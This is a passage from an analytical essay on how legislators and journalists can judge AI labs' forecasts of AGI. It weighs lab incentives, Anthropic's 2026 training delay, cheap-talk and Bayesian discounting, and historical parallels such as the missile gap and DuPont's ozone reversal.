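Selection also affects people outside the labs. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) warn in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organization RAND, that surveys of AI experts may include too many optimists, since people who are optimistic about the field are more likely to enter it.

### Did the view come before the interest?

Someone who held a belief before it was profitable can't have invented it for profit. Amodei says he entered AI in 2014 and was working on its risks by 2016, five years before Anthropic existed. For that work, he links to a paper he wrote with several colleagues. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* discusses accidents such as a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase or hides a mess instead of cleaning it up.

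That paper is good evidence that he worried about AI early, but not that he expected a takeoff soon, because it doesn't forecast one. An old statement helps only if it makes the same claim as the new one. Shane Legg's 2011 estimate is more useful here because it gives a date for AGI, but Legg had co-founded DeepMind the year before, so he already had a stake in AI when he made it.

The test can also be unfair to people who changed their minds. Working on a technology is one of the best ways to learn about it. A researcher who joins a lab, sees its unreleased models and shortens their timeline may simply have responded to what they saw.

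### Does it change with the audience or the need for money?

A lab lying about AI risk would be tempted to frighten legislators and reassure investors. Anthropic gave both the same warning. Nolan notes that the company's stock prospectus said advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This is only weak evidence against lying, because a company can be sued for leaving a serious risk out of a prospectus. Comparing dates would reveal more. If a lab told Congress to expect a takeoff within two years but gave investors revenue projections that assumed ordinary growth, it would have to explain the difference. If it answered that investors would not have believed higher figures, it would be admitting that it adjusts its forecasts to its audience.

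Amodei's dates have been fairly stable. In October 2024 he gave 2026 as the earliest date for powerful AI. In January 2026, according to Sarma and colleagues, he told the World Economic Forum in Davos that models would perform like Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years. That June he again spoke of another year or two.

His dates moved slightly later as Anthropic raised more and more money, which is the opposite of what we would expect if he were shortening his forecasts to please investors. But the predicted date stayed about one to two years away, which is convenient for a company that is always raising money. Neither pattern shows whether the forecasts were accurate.

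Honest forecasters also change their dates, and a strong new model can shorten timelines and attract investors in the same month. It therefore helps to compare a lab's forecasts with those of people who saw the same model but had nothing to sell. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, now forecasts AI progress at the nonprofit AI Futures Project. He estimates how long a task, measured in human working time, AI must be able to complete 80 percent of the time before it can automate coding. In 2026 he cut that estimate from three years of work to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. When outsiders like Kokotajlo and the labs shift their forecasts in the same direction after the same release, the model is the most likely cause. A shift that only one lab makes, just before a funding round, deserves more suspicion.

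### Do private statements match public ones?

Lawsuits are the best source of private statements, because courts can force companies to hand over messages never meant for the public. In *Musk v. OpenAI*, Elon Musk sued the company he helped found, and the case made many of its early emails public. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Two years later, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two other founders, told Musk they were afraid he would end up with absolute control over AGI.

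OpenAI had no product to advertise at the time, so these emails are strong evidence that its founders took AGI seriously. They don't show that the founders were indifferent to money. In private notes from 2017, which also came out in the case, Brockman asked himself what would take him to $1 billion. A person can both want a fortune and believe a forecast, and motivated reasoning is most likely when both are true.

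Private messages can mislead, too. Altman was trying to recruit Musk, who was already known for his fear of AI, so the 2015 email was partly a sales pitch. Each side in a lawsuit also chooses which documents to emphasize. The emails are mostly about whether AGI is possible and who should control it, so they are better evidence that the people writing them thought AGI was important than that they expected it by any particular date.

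Jacob Coxon, who spent three years doing pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic, described a mismatch in the other direction. When he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt. He said executives and senior researchers expressed fear in private but made their views sound milder in the press. If he is right, the labs' public warnings are understated. But he didn't name them, and colleagues may voice more fear to someone they know is worried.

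Many people would also have to keep up the lie. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of competing labs signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which said that AI development might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing that development. So many signatures make it hard to believe that a few executives invented the danger. But they are weaker evidence against motivated reasoning or selection, since the signers chose to work in the industry and many of them probably own shares in it.

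### Does the forecaster pay for the belief?

A company's action is good evidence that it holds a belief if the action would make no sense without that belief. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on what the company gave up, whether it would have done the same thing anyway, and what it got in return.

Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the company sometimes does the right thing at a near-term sacrifice and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times it had less choice than outsiders could see.

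Anthropic's most prominent recent sacrifice is a delay in training its next model. Amodei announced it on November 30, 2026, eleven days after the company's stock began trading. Anthropic had put off pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said the company wanted to protect the model better against theft and improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. He said no incident had prompted the decision, and that the delay would continue if the company had not made enough progress by January. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

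**Some evidence suggests that the delay was a real sacrifice.** If the next model would bring in $6 billion a year, as in the earlier example, a six-week delay costs about $700 million, and a rival might take the lead in the meantime. The company also gave up some of its research staff. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. A fake delay would also be risky. One reader of StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) argued that an employee would expose it, and Coxon's resignation makes that threat credible.

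**Anthropic may have given up little.** Another reader of the same post suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models. It would then have spent the following weeks on post-training, the later stages of training that turn a raw model into a usable product, whether or not anyone called this a pause. Better security also protects the company's most valuable asset from thieves. And Anthropic needed good publicity. Nolan describes more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters on the day of the stock offering, and reports that days earlier a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety had said Anthropic was not a safe lab.

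The stock market's reaction made the delay look even less costly for Anthropic. Its shares had dipped below their offering price the week before the announcement, as Reuters noted. On the day of the announcement they closed up 15.9 percent, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). For a company of Anthropic's size, that is a gain of well over $100 billion in market value.

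This is less damning than it looks because investors often punish a company for a late product, so Amodei could not have counted on a rise. Investors may also have been reacting to unconfirmed rumors, which had spread over the weekend, that Anthropic had used AI to find new ways of defeating encryption. Still, nobody can cite a loss for shareholders as evidence that the company was sincere.

The delay will probably do little to postpone dangerous capabilities, mainly because Anthropic's research continues during it. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's median estimate of the effect as 2 to 3 days, although Lifland thinks the project's model slightly understates it.

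The 2 to 3 days figure doesn't prove that the delay was a publicity stunt, because it measures how much the delay improved safety, not how much it cost Anthropic. A company could lose $700 million on a delay that hardly helps. The estimate is a good reason not to count on the delay for protection. It would also be evidence about Anthropic's sincerity if the company had expected an equally small effect, but we don't know whether it did.

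Amodei announced a second measure that is less burdensome per model but may have a larger effect. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research aimed at making later models more capable. Lifland estimates that if the company kept this up throughout a takeoff, AI that matches the best human AI researchers would arrive about two weeks later, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. That result comes from the AI Futures Project's model, so it is not an independent check on Lifland's.

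Some critics argue that such small steps show Anthropic doesn't act as though it believes its own warnings. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that AI will escape control after six more generations of models, so waiting 14 days each time would delay this by 84 days. He thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should stop unconditionally, whatever competitors do.

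But a believer could have a reason to continue. Suppose Amodei thinks things have an 80 percent chance of going well if Anthropic builds the most powerful AI first, and a 60 percent chance if a rival does. If only Anthropic stopped, the chance of a good outcome would fall by 20 points. So he might take small steps alone and ask for a law that makes everyone take larger ones. He has done both, and the law he proposes would require all frontier labs to observe a waiting period of 60 to 90 days.

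The 20 points are the weak part of this defense, because motivated reasoning would lead a chief executive to believe that their own company is much safer than its competitors. A company that cared only about profit would also keep racing, so the fact that Anthropic is still racing is weak evidence of what Amodei believes.

Anthropic's records would help to decide between the two readings of the delay. Training schedules from before November would show whether it had really planned to start pretraining that month, and records of its computing use would show what its machines did instead. Embedded evaluators could check both. There will be another test in January if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress and a rival has just released a better model. For now, the staff transfers are better evidence of sincerity than the delay, because Amodei says they are indefinite and they don't look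 like part of a normal training cycle.

### Do people who give up their stake keep the view?

If pay sustains a belief, the belief should weaken when people leave and lose their shares. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company. He expected to lose his equity as a result, which he said made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth. After a public outcry, OpenAI said it wouldn't take the shares away, but he had already made his choice.

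He has kept his view since. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that he and five others wrote a July 2026 proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040, partly by slowing research and forcing labs to be more transparent.

Coxon's resignation is similar. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he gave up his equity to leave Anthropic. According to Kanchwala, in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, he quit two months before his stock options would have vested, around the time the company went public. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. This reply may be even more telling than the resignation, because employees who only wanted to promote their company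 would hardly say that.

These cases are strong evidence against lying, and fairly strong evidence against the theory that shares alone sustain the belief. They have three limits:

- **Leavers who lose the belief get less attention.** A researcher who decides that takeoff is decades away and takes a job at a bank is unlikely to make the news. A fair test would survey everyone who left, including the ones nobody has heard of.
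- **Leaving doesn't undo selection.** Kokotajlo and Coxon may have gone to work at the labs because they already thought AI would soon be very powerful.
- **Leavers acquire new interests.** Kokotajlo's nonprofit gets its influence from its forecasts. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed. He co-founded an organization that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies, so he also gains when people worry about them.

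A new financial interest matters less if it pays much worse than the old one. Someone who gives up most of their wealth and then earns a modest living by giving the same warning probably believes it.

### Do companies with similar interests disagree?

Heads of companies in the same position give different dates, which suggests that interest alone does not determine their forecasts. At Davos in January 2026, Amodei and Hassabis discussed AGI on the same panel. Amodei expected Nobel-level AI within one to two years, while Hassabis put the chance of AGI by the end of the decade at about 50 percent. Hassabis argued that coding and mathematics are easier to automate because a computer can quickly check the answers, whereas checking an answer in the natural sciences may require an experiment.

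So at least one of them based their forecast on something other than the industry's shared interest. They may also have been forecasting different things, since Hassabis uses AGI to mean a system with every human cognitive ability, including the ability to come up with new scientific theories.

But their interests were not identical. Google can fund AI research from its advertising revenue, while Anthropic depended on outside investors and was months away from selling shares. The executive whose company needed money more had the shorter timeline, as we would expect from motivated reasoning. One pair of executives can't establish that pattern, but because the difference fits it, their disagreement does little to show that Amodei's forecast was unaffected by his interests.

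Both men also expected AGI much sooner than most researchers did. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which the median researcher gave machines a 50 percent chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047. That gap might suggest that people who expect AGI soon are more likely to end up leading the industry, but progress since the survey has made the researchers' estimate look too late.

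Agreement between the labs is even less informative. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) records that Hassabis joined Altman and Musk in backing Amodei's September call for a slowdown on the day he made it. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, had dissented two days earlier. The division closely follows their commercial interests. They could all be sincere, but a legislator shouldn't count the three endorsements as independent opinions or treat Huang's dissent as neutral.

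### Does huge investment prove sincere belief?

People who defend the labs' forecasts often cite how much companies are spending on AI. Sarma and colleagues report that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta planned to invest more than $300 billion in AI infrastructure in 2025, and the four have increased their spending since. By comparison, the most ambitious project of the 1980s AI boom, a database of common-sense knowledge called Cyc, received about $500 million over a decade. Companies don't usually spend this much on something they privately think is a fantasy, so the spending is good evidence that they aren't lying when they say AI will be important.

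The companies' spending is weaker evidence that their forecasts are right. RAND's main objection is that the reasoning is circular. The companies that spend the most often make the boldest forecasts, so neither the spending nor the forecast independently confirms the other. Investors persuaded by a lab's forecast pay for data centers, and the lab's supporters then cite the data centers as evidence that serious people expect a takeoff. The investment would be independent evidence only if the investors had reached their view without relying on the lab's.

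Competition can also make a company spend heavily on an outcome it thinks unlikely. Suppose a company would lose $3 trillion in value if a rival built transformative AI first, and that $200 billion of data centers would prevent this. The spending is worthwhile if the company thinks there is at least a 7 percent chance that such AI arrives soon. An outsider can infer only from this spending that the company's estimate is probably above 7 percent, which is far from a confident forecast. Sarma and colleagues add that a few giant companies hold much of the available capital and have few other investments as attractive, which may partly explain the scale of spending.

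Most of the spending also makes sense without a takeoff. A data center can earn back its cost by running ordinary business software and chatbots for ten years. Building one is a bet that customers will pay for AI, and someone who expects steady progress and no catastrophe could make the same bet.

An executive's personal trades may be better evidence of what they believe than the company's budget, because the executive is risking their own money. Executives of American public companies have to report when they buy or sell their company's shares, and since November this has applied to Anthropic's executives. If an executive forecasts enormous growth within two years while selling as many shares as the rules allow, a journalist should ask why. The reason may be innocent, such as wanting to give the money away or diversify.

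## Deciding how much to discount an interested forecast

Suppose a legislator's aide applies the tests of motive and concludes that a lab's forecast of takeoff was heavily influenced by its next funding round. The aide hasn't yet learned anything about AI. Rejecting a claim because of its source, without examining the claim itself, is called the genetic fallacy. In 1941 the writer C. S. Lewis mocked a common form of it, in which a critic assumes that someone is wrong and then explains what led them to the error.

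A motive can reduce the value of a bare assertion. If an executive says that takeoff is two years away because of what the company's unreleased models can do, listeners have only the executive's word, so the value of the claim depends on who is speaking. If the executive publishes the tests along with the results, other people can rerun the tests and should get the same scores whatever the executive wanted. The soundness of an argument also depends on its premises and logic, not on who makes it.

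Most forecasts mix claims that others can check with claims that rest on the forecaster's judgment, so the aide should separate them before discounting anything. Amodei's September warning about a swarm of AI agents relied partly on an attack that had already happened, which outsiders can investigate. It also relied on an inference that a more capable swarm could do much more damage, which anyone can evaluate. The aide should discount only his figure of 6 to 12 months, because readers have little evidence for it besides his judgment.

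### Why interested talk carries less information

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it, isn't bound by it, and no one can verify it. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modeled a well-informed speaker advising a listener whose decision affects them both. They found that once each side allows for the other's incentives, the speaker reveals only a range in which the truth lies. Under some further assumptions, the listener learns more when the two sides' interests are more alike.

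Suppose a lab knows when takeoff will happen, while legislators consider every date in the next 20 years equally likely. The lab always wants them to believe that takeoff is two years closer than it is. If legislators believed whatever exact date the lab gave, it would subtract two years from the true one. They would learn to add the two years back, the lab would start subtracting four, and before long legislators would learn nothing from an exact date.

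The lab could still credibly send two vague messages, "within 14 years" and "later than that". Legislators will guess the middle of whichever range they hear, which is 7 years for the first and 17 for the second. If the truth is 15 years, the lab wants them to believe 13. Since 17 is closer to 13 than 7 is, the lab does best by truthfully saying "later than that". But if it wanted them to believe a date five years too early instead of two, they could learn nothing from any message it sent. If it wanted them to be wrong by only half a year, it could credibly distinguish up to four ranges.

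A listener should treat a lab's precise date as a vaguer claim, such as "fairly soon". How much vaguer depends on how closely the lab's interests match the listener's on that subject. A lab and a legislator both want to keep a dangerous model away from thieves, so the lab's warning about theft deserves more trust than its forecast of takeoff.

Real forecasts aren't pure cheap talk, because investors can sue over misleading ones and forecasters who are often wrong lose credibility. The model also assumes that listeners know how far the speaker's interests differ from theirs, but an aide has to estimate this.

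### The arithmetic of a discount

How much to discount a forecast depends on how often the forecaster would make the same forecast if it were false. Suppose, for illustration, that a legislator thinks there is a 30 percent chance that AI will automate AI research by the end of 2029, and then a lab says that it will.

Suppose the lab would say "soon" 95 percent of the time if automation were going to arrive by the date, and 70 percent of the time if it weren't. The legislator's starting estimate of 30 percent means that automation arrives by the date in 300 of 1,000 situations like this one, and the lab says "soon" in 285 of those. It doesn't arrive by then in the other 700, but the lab still says "soon" in 490 of them. So the lab says "soon" 775 times and is right 285 times, or about 37 percent of the time. The legislator should raise the estimate from 30 percent to about 37.

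The likelihood ratio is how much more likely someone is to make a forecast if it is true than if it is false. Here it is 95 divided by 70, or about 1.4. A ratio of 1 would leave the legislator's estimate at 30 percent. The table compares the lab with a disinterested expert and with an investor who would lose money if lawmakers expected fast progress.

| Who says what | Chance of saying it if true | Chance of saying it if false | Likelihood ratio | New estimate |
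|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab says "soon" | 95% | 70% | 1.4 | 37% |
| Disinterested expert says "soon" | 80% | 20% | 4 | 63% |
| Investor says "soon" | 30% | 5% | 6 | 72% |
| Lab says "not soon" | 5% | 30% | 0.17 | 7% |
| Disinterested expert says "not soon" | 20% | 80% | 0.25 | 10% |
| Investor says "not soon" | 70% | 95% | 0.74 | 24% |

A forecast is most informative when it goes against the forecaster's interest. "Not soon" lowers the estimate more when it comes from the lab than from the expert, and "soon" raises it more when it comes from the investor. A journalist who knows what a company usually says about timelines should pay most attention when it says the opposite.

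The 70 percent figure is the hardest to choose, and the tests of motive are mainly useful for estimating it. If they suggest that the lab would say "soon" only 50 percent of the time when that was false, the legislator's estimate rises to 45 percent. If they suggest 90 percent, the estimate rises only to 31 percent. Because of selection, 90 percent could be the right figure even for an honest lab.

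The method can go wrong in two ways even if the inputs are good. If three labs say "soon" and the legislator updates separately for each, the estimate rises to 52 percent, which is too high unless the labs reached their views independently. The legislator may also have arrived at 30 percent by reading essays from the labs, in which case the labs' forecasts have already influenced the estimate and shouldn't count again.

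### Does the discount change the decision?

A legislator often doesn't need to decide how much to trust the lab. Suppose a policy costs $10 million and would prevent a $40 million loss if AI research is automated by the date. The policy is worthwhile if the chance of that is above 10 divided by 40, or 25 percent. The legislator's estimate was 30 percent at the start, and it would be 37 percent after hearing the lab or 63 percent after hearing the disinterested expert. All three estimates are above 25 percent, so even a legislator who ignored the lab completely should vote yes. The vote would change only if the lab or the expert said "not soon."

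If the policy costs 20, the threshold is 50 percent, and the source matters. A legislator who heard "soon" from the expert should vote for the policy, while one who heard it from the lab should vote against it or look for better evidence. An aide can save a lot of work by calculating the threshold before investigating anyone's motives.

The calculation assumes that the policy always works and does no good if automation comes later. If the policy would prevent the loss only half the time, the threshold at a cost of 10 rises to 50 percent. A policy that also helps with ordinary cybercrime would have a lower threshold. Interested parties usually supply the estimates of cost and loss too. Companies that oppose a rule tend to exaggerate its cost, and a lab that wants the rule may exaggerate the loss, so those estimates need the same scrutiny as the date.

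### Rules triggered by measured capability

Legislators can avoid much of the argument about dates by writing a rule that takes effect when AI reaches a measured level of ability. For example, a law might require government review of any model that can complete a month-long AI research project without help. The requirement would begin when a model could first do this, whether in 2028 or 2045, and until then developers would pay for little beyond testing. Felstead suggested a law of this kind, which would require developers to stop when their models reach specified dangerous abilities.

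Such a trigger can greatly lower the probability needed to justify action. Suppose regular testing costs 2 whatever happens, and the restrictions cost 20 but apply only if the ability appears. The rule is then worthwhile if the ability has more than a 10 percent chance of appearing, compared with 50 percent when the restrictions applied regardless. A legislator could support it after hearing "soon" from either the lab or the expert.

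A trigger is only as reliable as the measurement it depends on. A lab that wants to avoid the restrictions has a reason to test its models carelessly, and companies will lobby over where to set the trigger. Current proposals mostly use the amount of computation in training as a proxy for a model's ability. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) accept that computation can be a poor guide to risk, but think it may be the only workable one until government agencies can evaluate models well.

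A fast takeoff is a harder problem, because the rule fails if AI goes from the trigger to a dangerous level in six months and the agency needs a year to respond. Legislators can set the trigger well below the dangerous level, but how far below depends on how quickly they expect AI to improve. So they still need a forecast of the speed of takeoff, even if they no longer need one of its date.

### Drug trials and selective publication

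Medicine has the best measurements of how financial interest affects published evidence. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review by Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical research, combined papers comparing manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with studies that had other funding. It included 75 papers covering more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the sponsor's product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion. If 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would.

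The standard checks for bias in a study's methods didn't explain the difference. Sponsored studies were better at blinding, which means hiding from participants and researchers who is getting which treatment, but their conclusions agreed with their own results less often. A reader who examined only the methods would have missed the problem.

Drugs might do better in company-funded trials because companies choose better drugs to test. To account for this, Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, compared differently funded trials of the same psychiatric drugs. For example, Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor beat Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three with other funding. Across the full sample, a drug seemed 49 percent more effective when its manufacturer sponsored the trial.

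Most of this effect came from selective publication. Trials in which the sponsor's drug did well were more likely to be published, so the available evidence could mislead doctors even if every published trial was honest. The effect was smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require researchers to register trials in advance.

A lab can mislead legislators with accurate charts by showing only the tests that support its forecast. An aide who receives a chart showing rapid progress should ask which other tests the lab ran, and whether it chose which ones to report before it saw the results.

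Oostrom's work also shows why discounting interested claims shouldn't mean dismissing them. By her rough calculation, discounting sponsored results properly would mean about 10 percent fewer approvals of psychiatric drugs and 8 to 18 percent fewer prescriptions. Industry funds an estimated 70 percent of trials, so a regulator who ignored all industry-funded trials would lose most of the evidence. These figures can't be applied directly to AI forecasts, because a trial measures what a drug does now, while a forecast concerns something that hasn't happened.

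### The missile gap

In the late 1950s, many Americans believed the Soviet Union was building intercontinental missiles much faster than the United States. The evidence was mainly a few test flights, the Sputnik launch and Soviet boasts. According to the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), the Air Force had expected the Soviets to have 200 missiles on launchers by mid-1961, the CIA had expected 150, and the Army and Navy had expected 50.

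The military's estimates matched its budget interests. A large Soviet force was a reason to give the Air Force more bombers and missiles, while the Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money.

Satellite photographs did the most to settle the question. A September 1961 intelligence estimate, published in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), reduced the figure to between 10 and 25 launchers. Even that may have been too high, since analysts later concluded that the Soviets had deployed their first-generation missile on only four launchers at a single site, according to the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963).

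Distrust of the Air Force was justified, but suspicion also misled people. The journalist Fred Kaplan, in a chapter reprinted in the CIA's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, writes that very few people at the CIA or in the Air Force took the Army and Navy's estimate seriously, partly because those services stood to gain from a low number. That was the genetic fallacy, and it led them to dismiss the most accurate estimate they had. Taking the midpoint of the rival services' estimates would not have worked either, because halfway between 50 and 200 is 125, five times the top of the later range.

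The CIA had no missile program of its own to protect, yet its estimate was at least six times too high. A disinterested source deserves a likelihood ratio of 4 only if it knows something about the subject, and in 1960 nobody knew much about how many missiles the Soviets had deployed.

Agreement between enemies was misleading too. In February 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev announced that his country was mass-producing intercontinental missiles. People usually find a claim more credible when two adversaries both make it, but Khrushchev wanted to look strong, and the Air Force benefited from a strong enemy. Similarly, a lab and an activist group that campaigns against it could both gain from the same alarming forecast.

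Better evidence improved the forecasts as well as the count of existing launchers. After the photographs came in, the Air Force still believed that the Soviets had about 50 launchers and would have about 250 by mid-1963. The main estimate for that date was 75 to 125. In October 1963, analysts put the number at 105 to 120, not counting about 15 at a test site.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

The history of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) shows that warnings from people who profit from them can be true, even though the missile gap might suggest that such warnings are usually false. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, foam packaging and other products, and the chemicals damaged the ozone layer, which shields life on Earth from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont was the world's largest producer of CFCs.

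DuPont led the industry's opposition to further controls on CFCs from 1975 to 1986, publicly denying that the science justified cuts (Smith 1998). Then it changed sides and lobbied for a binding international agreement. By then it had something to gain. Dialogue Earth reports that in 1980 DuPont had patented a process for making the leading substitute, and that in 1988 one of its executives spoke of "a billion-pound market" for alternatives. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe 1997) argues that CFCs were becoming less profitable, and that international regulation offered DuPont and a few other producers the chance of more profitable markets.

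The limits in the resulting treaty, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, rested on sound science that didn't depend on DuPont's word, although the treaty looks like capture if judged by motive alone. It has halted 99 percent of global production of ozone-depleting substances, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018). The radiation that the ozone layer blocks causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops, so a legislator who voted against limits because DuPont would profit from them would have made a serious mistake.

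DuPont's interests had also shaped what it said before it changed sides. According to *Du Pont*, a critical account by Greenpeace, the company told Congress as late as 1987 that there was "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation". Rules in the United States alone would have restricted DuPont but not its foreign competitors, so it had a reason to oppose them and support a treaty. The company had a stake both when it denied the danger and when it asked for limits, and only evidence about the atmosphere could show which position was right.

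Environmental groups applauded when DuPont announced in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* quoted one of their lawyers as saying that "a late conversion is better than no conversion at all". A legislator can treat a lab's support for a good rule the same way. AI is a harder case, however, because nobody can directly measure a takeoff that hasn't begun, whereas scientists could measure ozone loss before the treaty.

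### When demands for proof serve industry

Companies also benefit when people who distrust forecasts wait for proof, because waiting delays regulation. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell warn that industries facing regulation have often used calls for more evidence to postpone it, as tobacco companies did in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s. They quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who helped run such a campaign and later regretted it. Green called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

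Casper and colleagues find similar language in the debate over AI. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen's venture firm, argued that lawmakers should keep to existing rules until they understood what risks AI adds to those of other computer systems. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article, called for a high standard of evidence before governments make major policy commitments. Casper and colleagues report that the article didn't disclose the ties that five of its seventeen authors had to for-profit companies.

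That omission is a good reason to discount the article's unsupported judgments. But rejecting its argument because of those ties would be the same mistake as rejecting a lab's argument because the lab sells AI. Casper and colleagues accept part of the argument, agreeing that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone rules on what developers may do with AI.

They think the opposite is true of rules about how developers work, such as requirements to register models, assess risks and report incidents. These rules usually cost less, and they produce the evidence that skeptics want. Casper and colleagues call the danger of unnecessary paperwork practically negligible. This understates the burden on small developers, but lawmakers can exempt them.

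The decision threshold shows how much proof it is reasonable to demand. A person who wants to be 95 percent certain before accepting a rule that would prevent a loss of 40 is in effect claiming that the rule costs 38. For a reporting rule that costs 1 and would lead to action that prevents the loss half the time, 5 percent is enough. Even the 7 percent estimate that remains after the lab has said "not soon" would justify that rule. A company that still wants to wait should have to explain why the rule is so expensive.

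## Scoring past forecasts against what happened

A legislator's aide doesn't have to guess entirely how often a lab would say "soon" when it wasn't true. Some of the companies' earlier forecasts have come due, and so have some from people who expected slow progress. Scoring a forecast takes four steps:

1. Write down the exact words, who said them and when.
2. Decide what would fulfill the forecast, before looking up what happened.
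3. Find the outcome, preferably from someone other than the forecaster.
4. Work out how large the error was and whether the forecaster expected the event too soon or too late.

The exact words matter because different versions of the same forecast can circulate at once. In 2025 Anthropic wrote on its website that it expected powerful AI to "emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". In the formal proposals it was summarizing, Anthropic (2025) wrote only that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". The website version could prove wrong, but the formal one is very hard to refute. A third version, from the same month, appears in the transcript of the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. Amodei said there, with 70 to 80 percent confidence, that he expected AI at the level of Nobel Prize winners in two, three or "maybe four years". Critics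 will tend to quote the first version and supporters the third, so the aide should record all three.

The Millennium Prize Problems show why the second step matters. These are seven famous mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes in 2000. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), a Forecasting Research Institute survey, experts gave AI a 10 percent chance of solving one, or substantially helping to, by 2027. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that OpenAI released a solution to one of them, the Navier-Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, in September 2026. The experts' 10 percent therefore looks much too low.

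But the institute's rules require two years to pass after publication before a solution counts, so a solution published in 2026 can't qualify until 2028. Dan Mayland, a professional forecaster, explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that he gave a probability of only 2 percent because of this rule. His forecast answered the survey question very well, but it isn't evidence of what he thought AI could do by 2027.

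### Two measures of error

The Brier score is the usual measure for forecasts that give a probability. It is the squared difference between the probability, written as a number from 0 to 1, and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible one scores 1, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. The score for several forecasts is the average of their individual scores.

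Suppose a lab gives each of three events a 90 percent chance, a cautious forecaster gives each 40 percent, and only one of them happens. The lab scores 0.01 for that event and 0.81 for each of the others, an average of 0.54. The cautious forecaster scores 0.36, 0.16 and 0.16, an average of 0.23, which is better because squaring the errors penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If all three events had happened, the lab would have had the better average, 0.01 against 0.36.

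Executives often give a date without a probability. A simpler measure for these forecasts is lateness, the actual wait divided by the predicted wait. If someone predicts an event in six months and it takes a year, the lateness is 2. A lateness of 1 means the event came on time, and less than 1 means it came sooner than forecast. If the forecast is a range of dates, the midpoint is a fair choice for the predicted date. If the event hasn't happened yet, the wait so far gives a minimum lateness.

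Lateness exaggerates the errors of people who make forecasts just before an event. Someone who says an event is a year away when it is a month away scores 0.08, though they were wrong by only 11 months. Lateness also can't be calculated for a claim such as "very far away", which gives no date.

### AI writing 90 percent of code

At the same event in March 2025, Amodei said he thought AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months, and that in twelve months it "may" be writing essentially all of it. He didn't say whose code he meant. The Information checked the forecast after six months and took it to mean all code. The forecast does better if only Anthropic's code counts, because a company that makes an AI coding tool is likely to use it more than most companies do.

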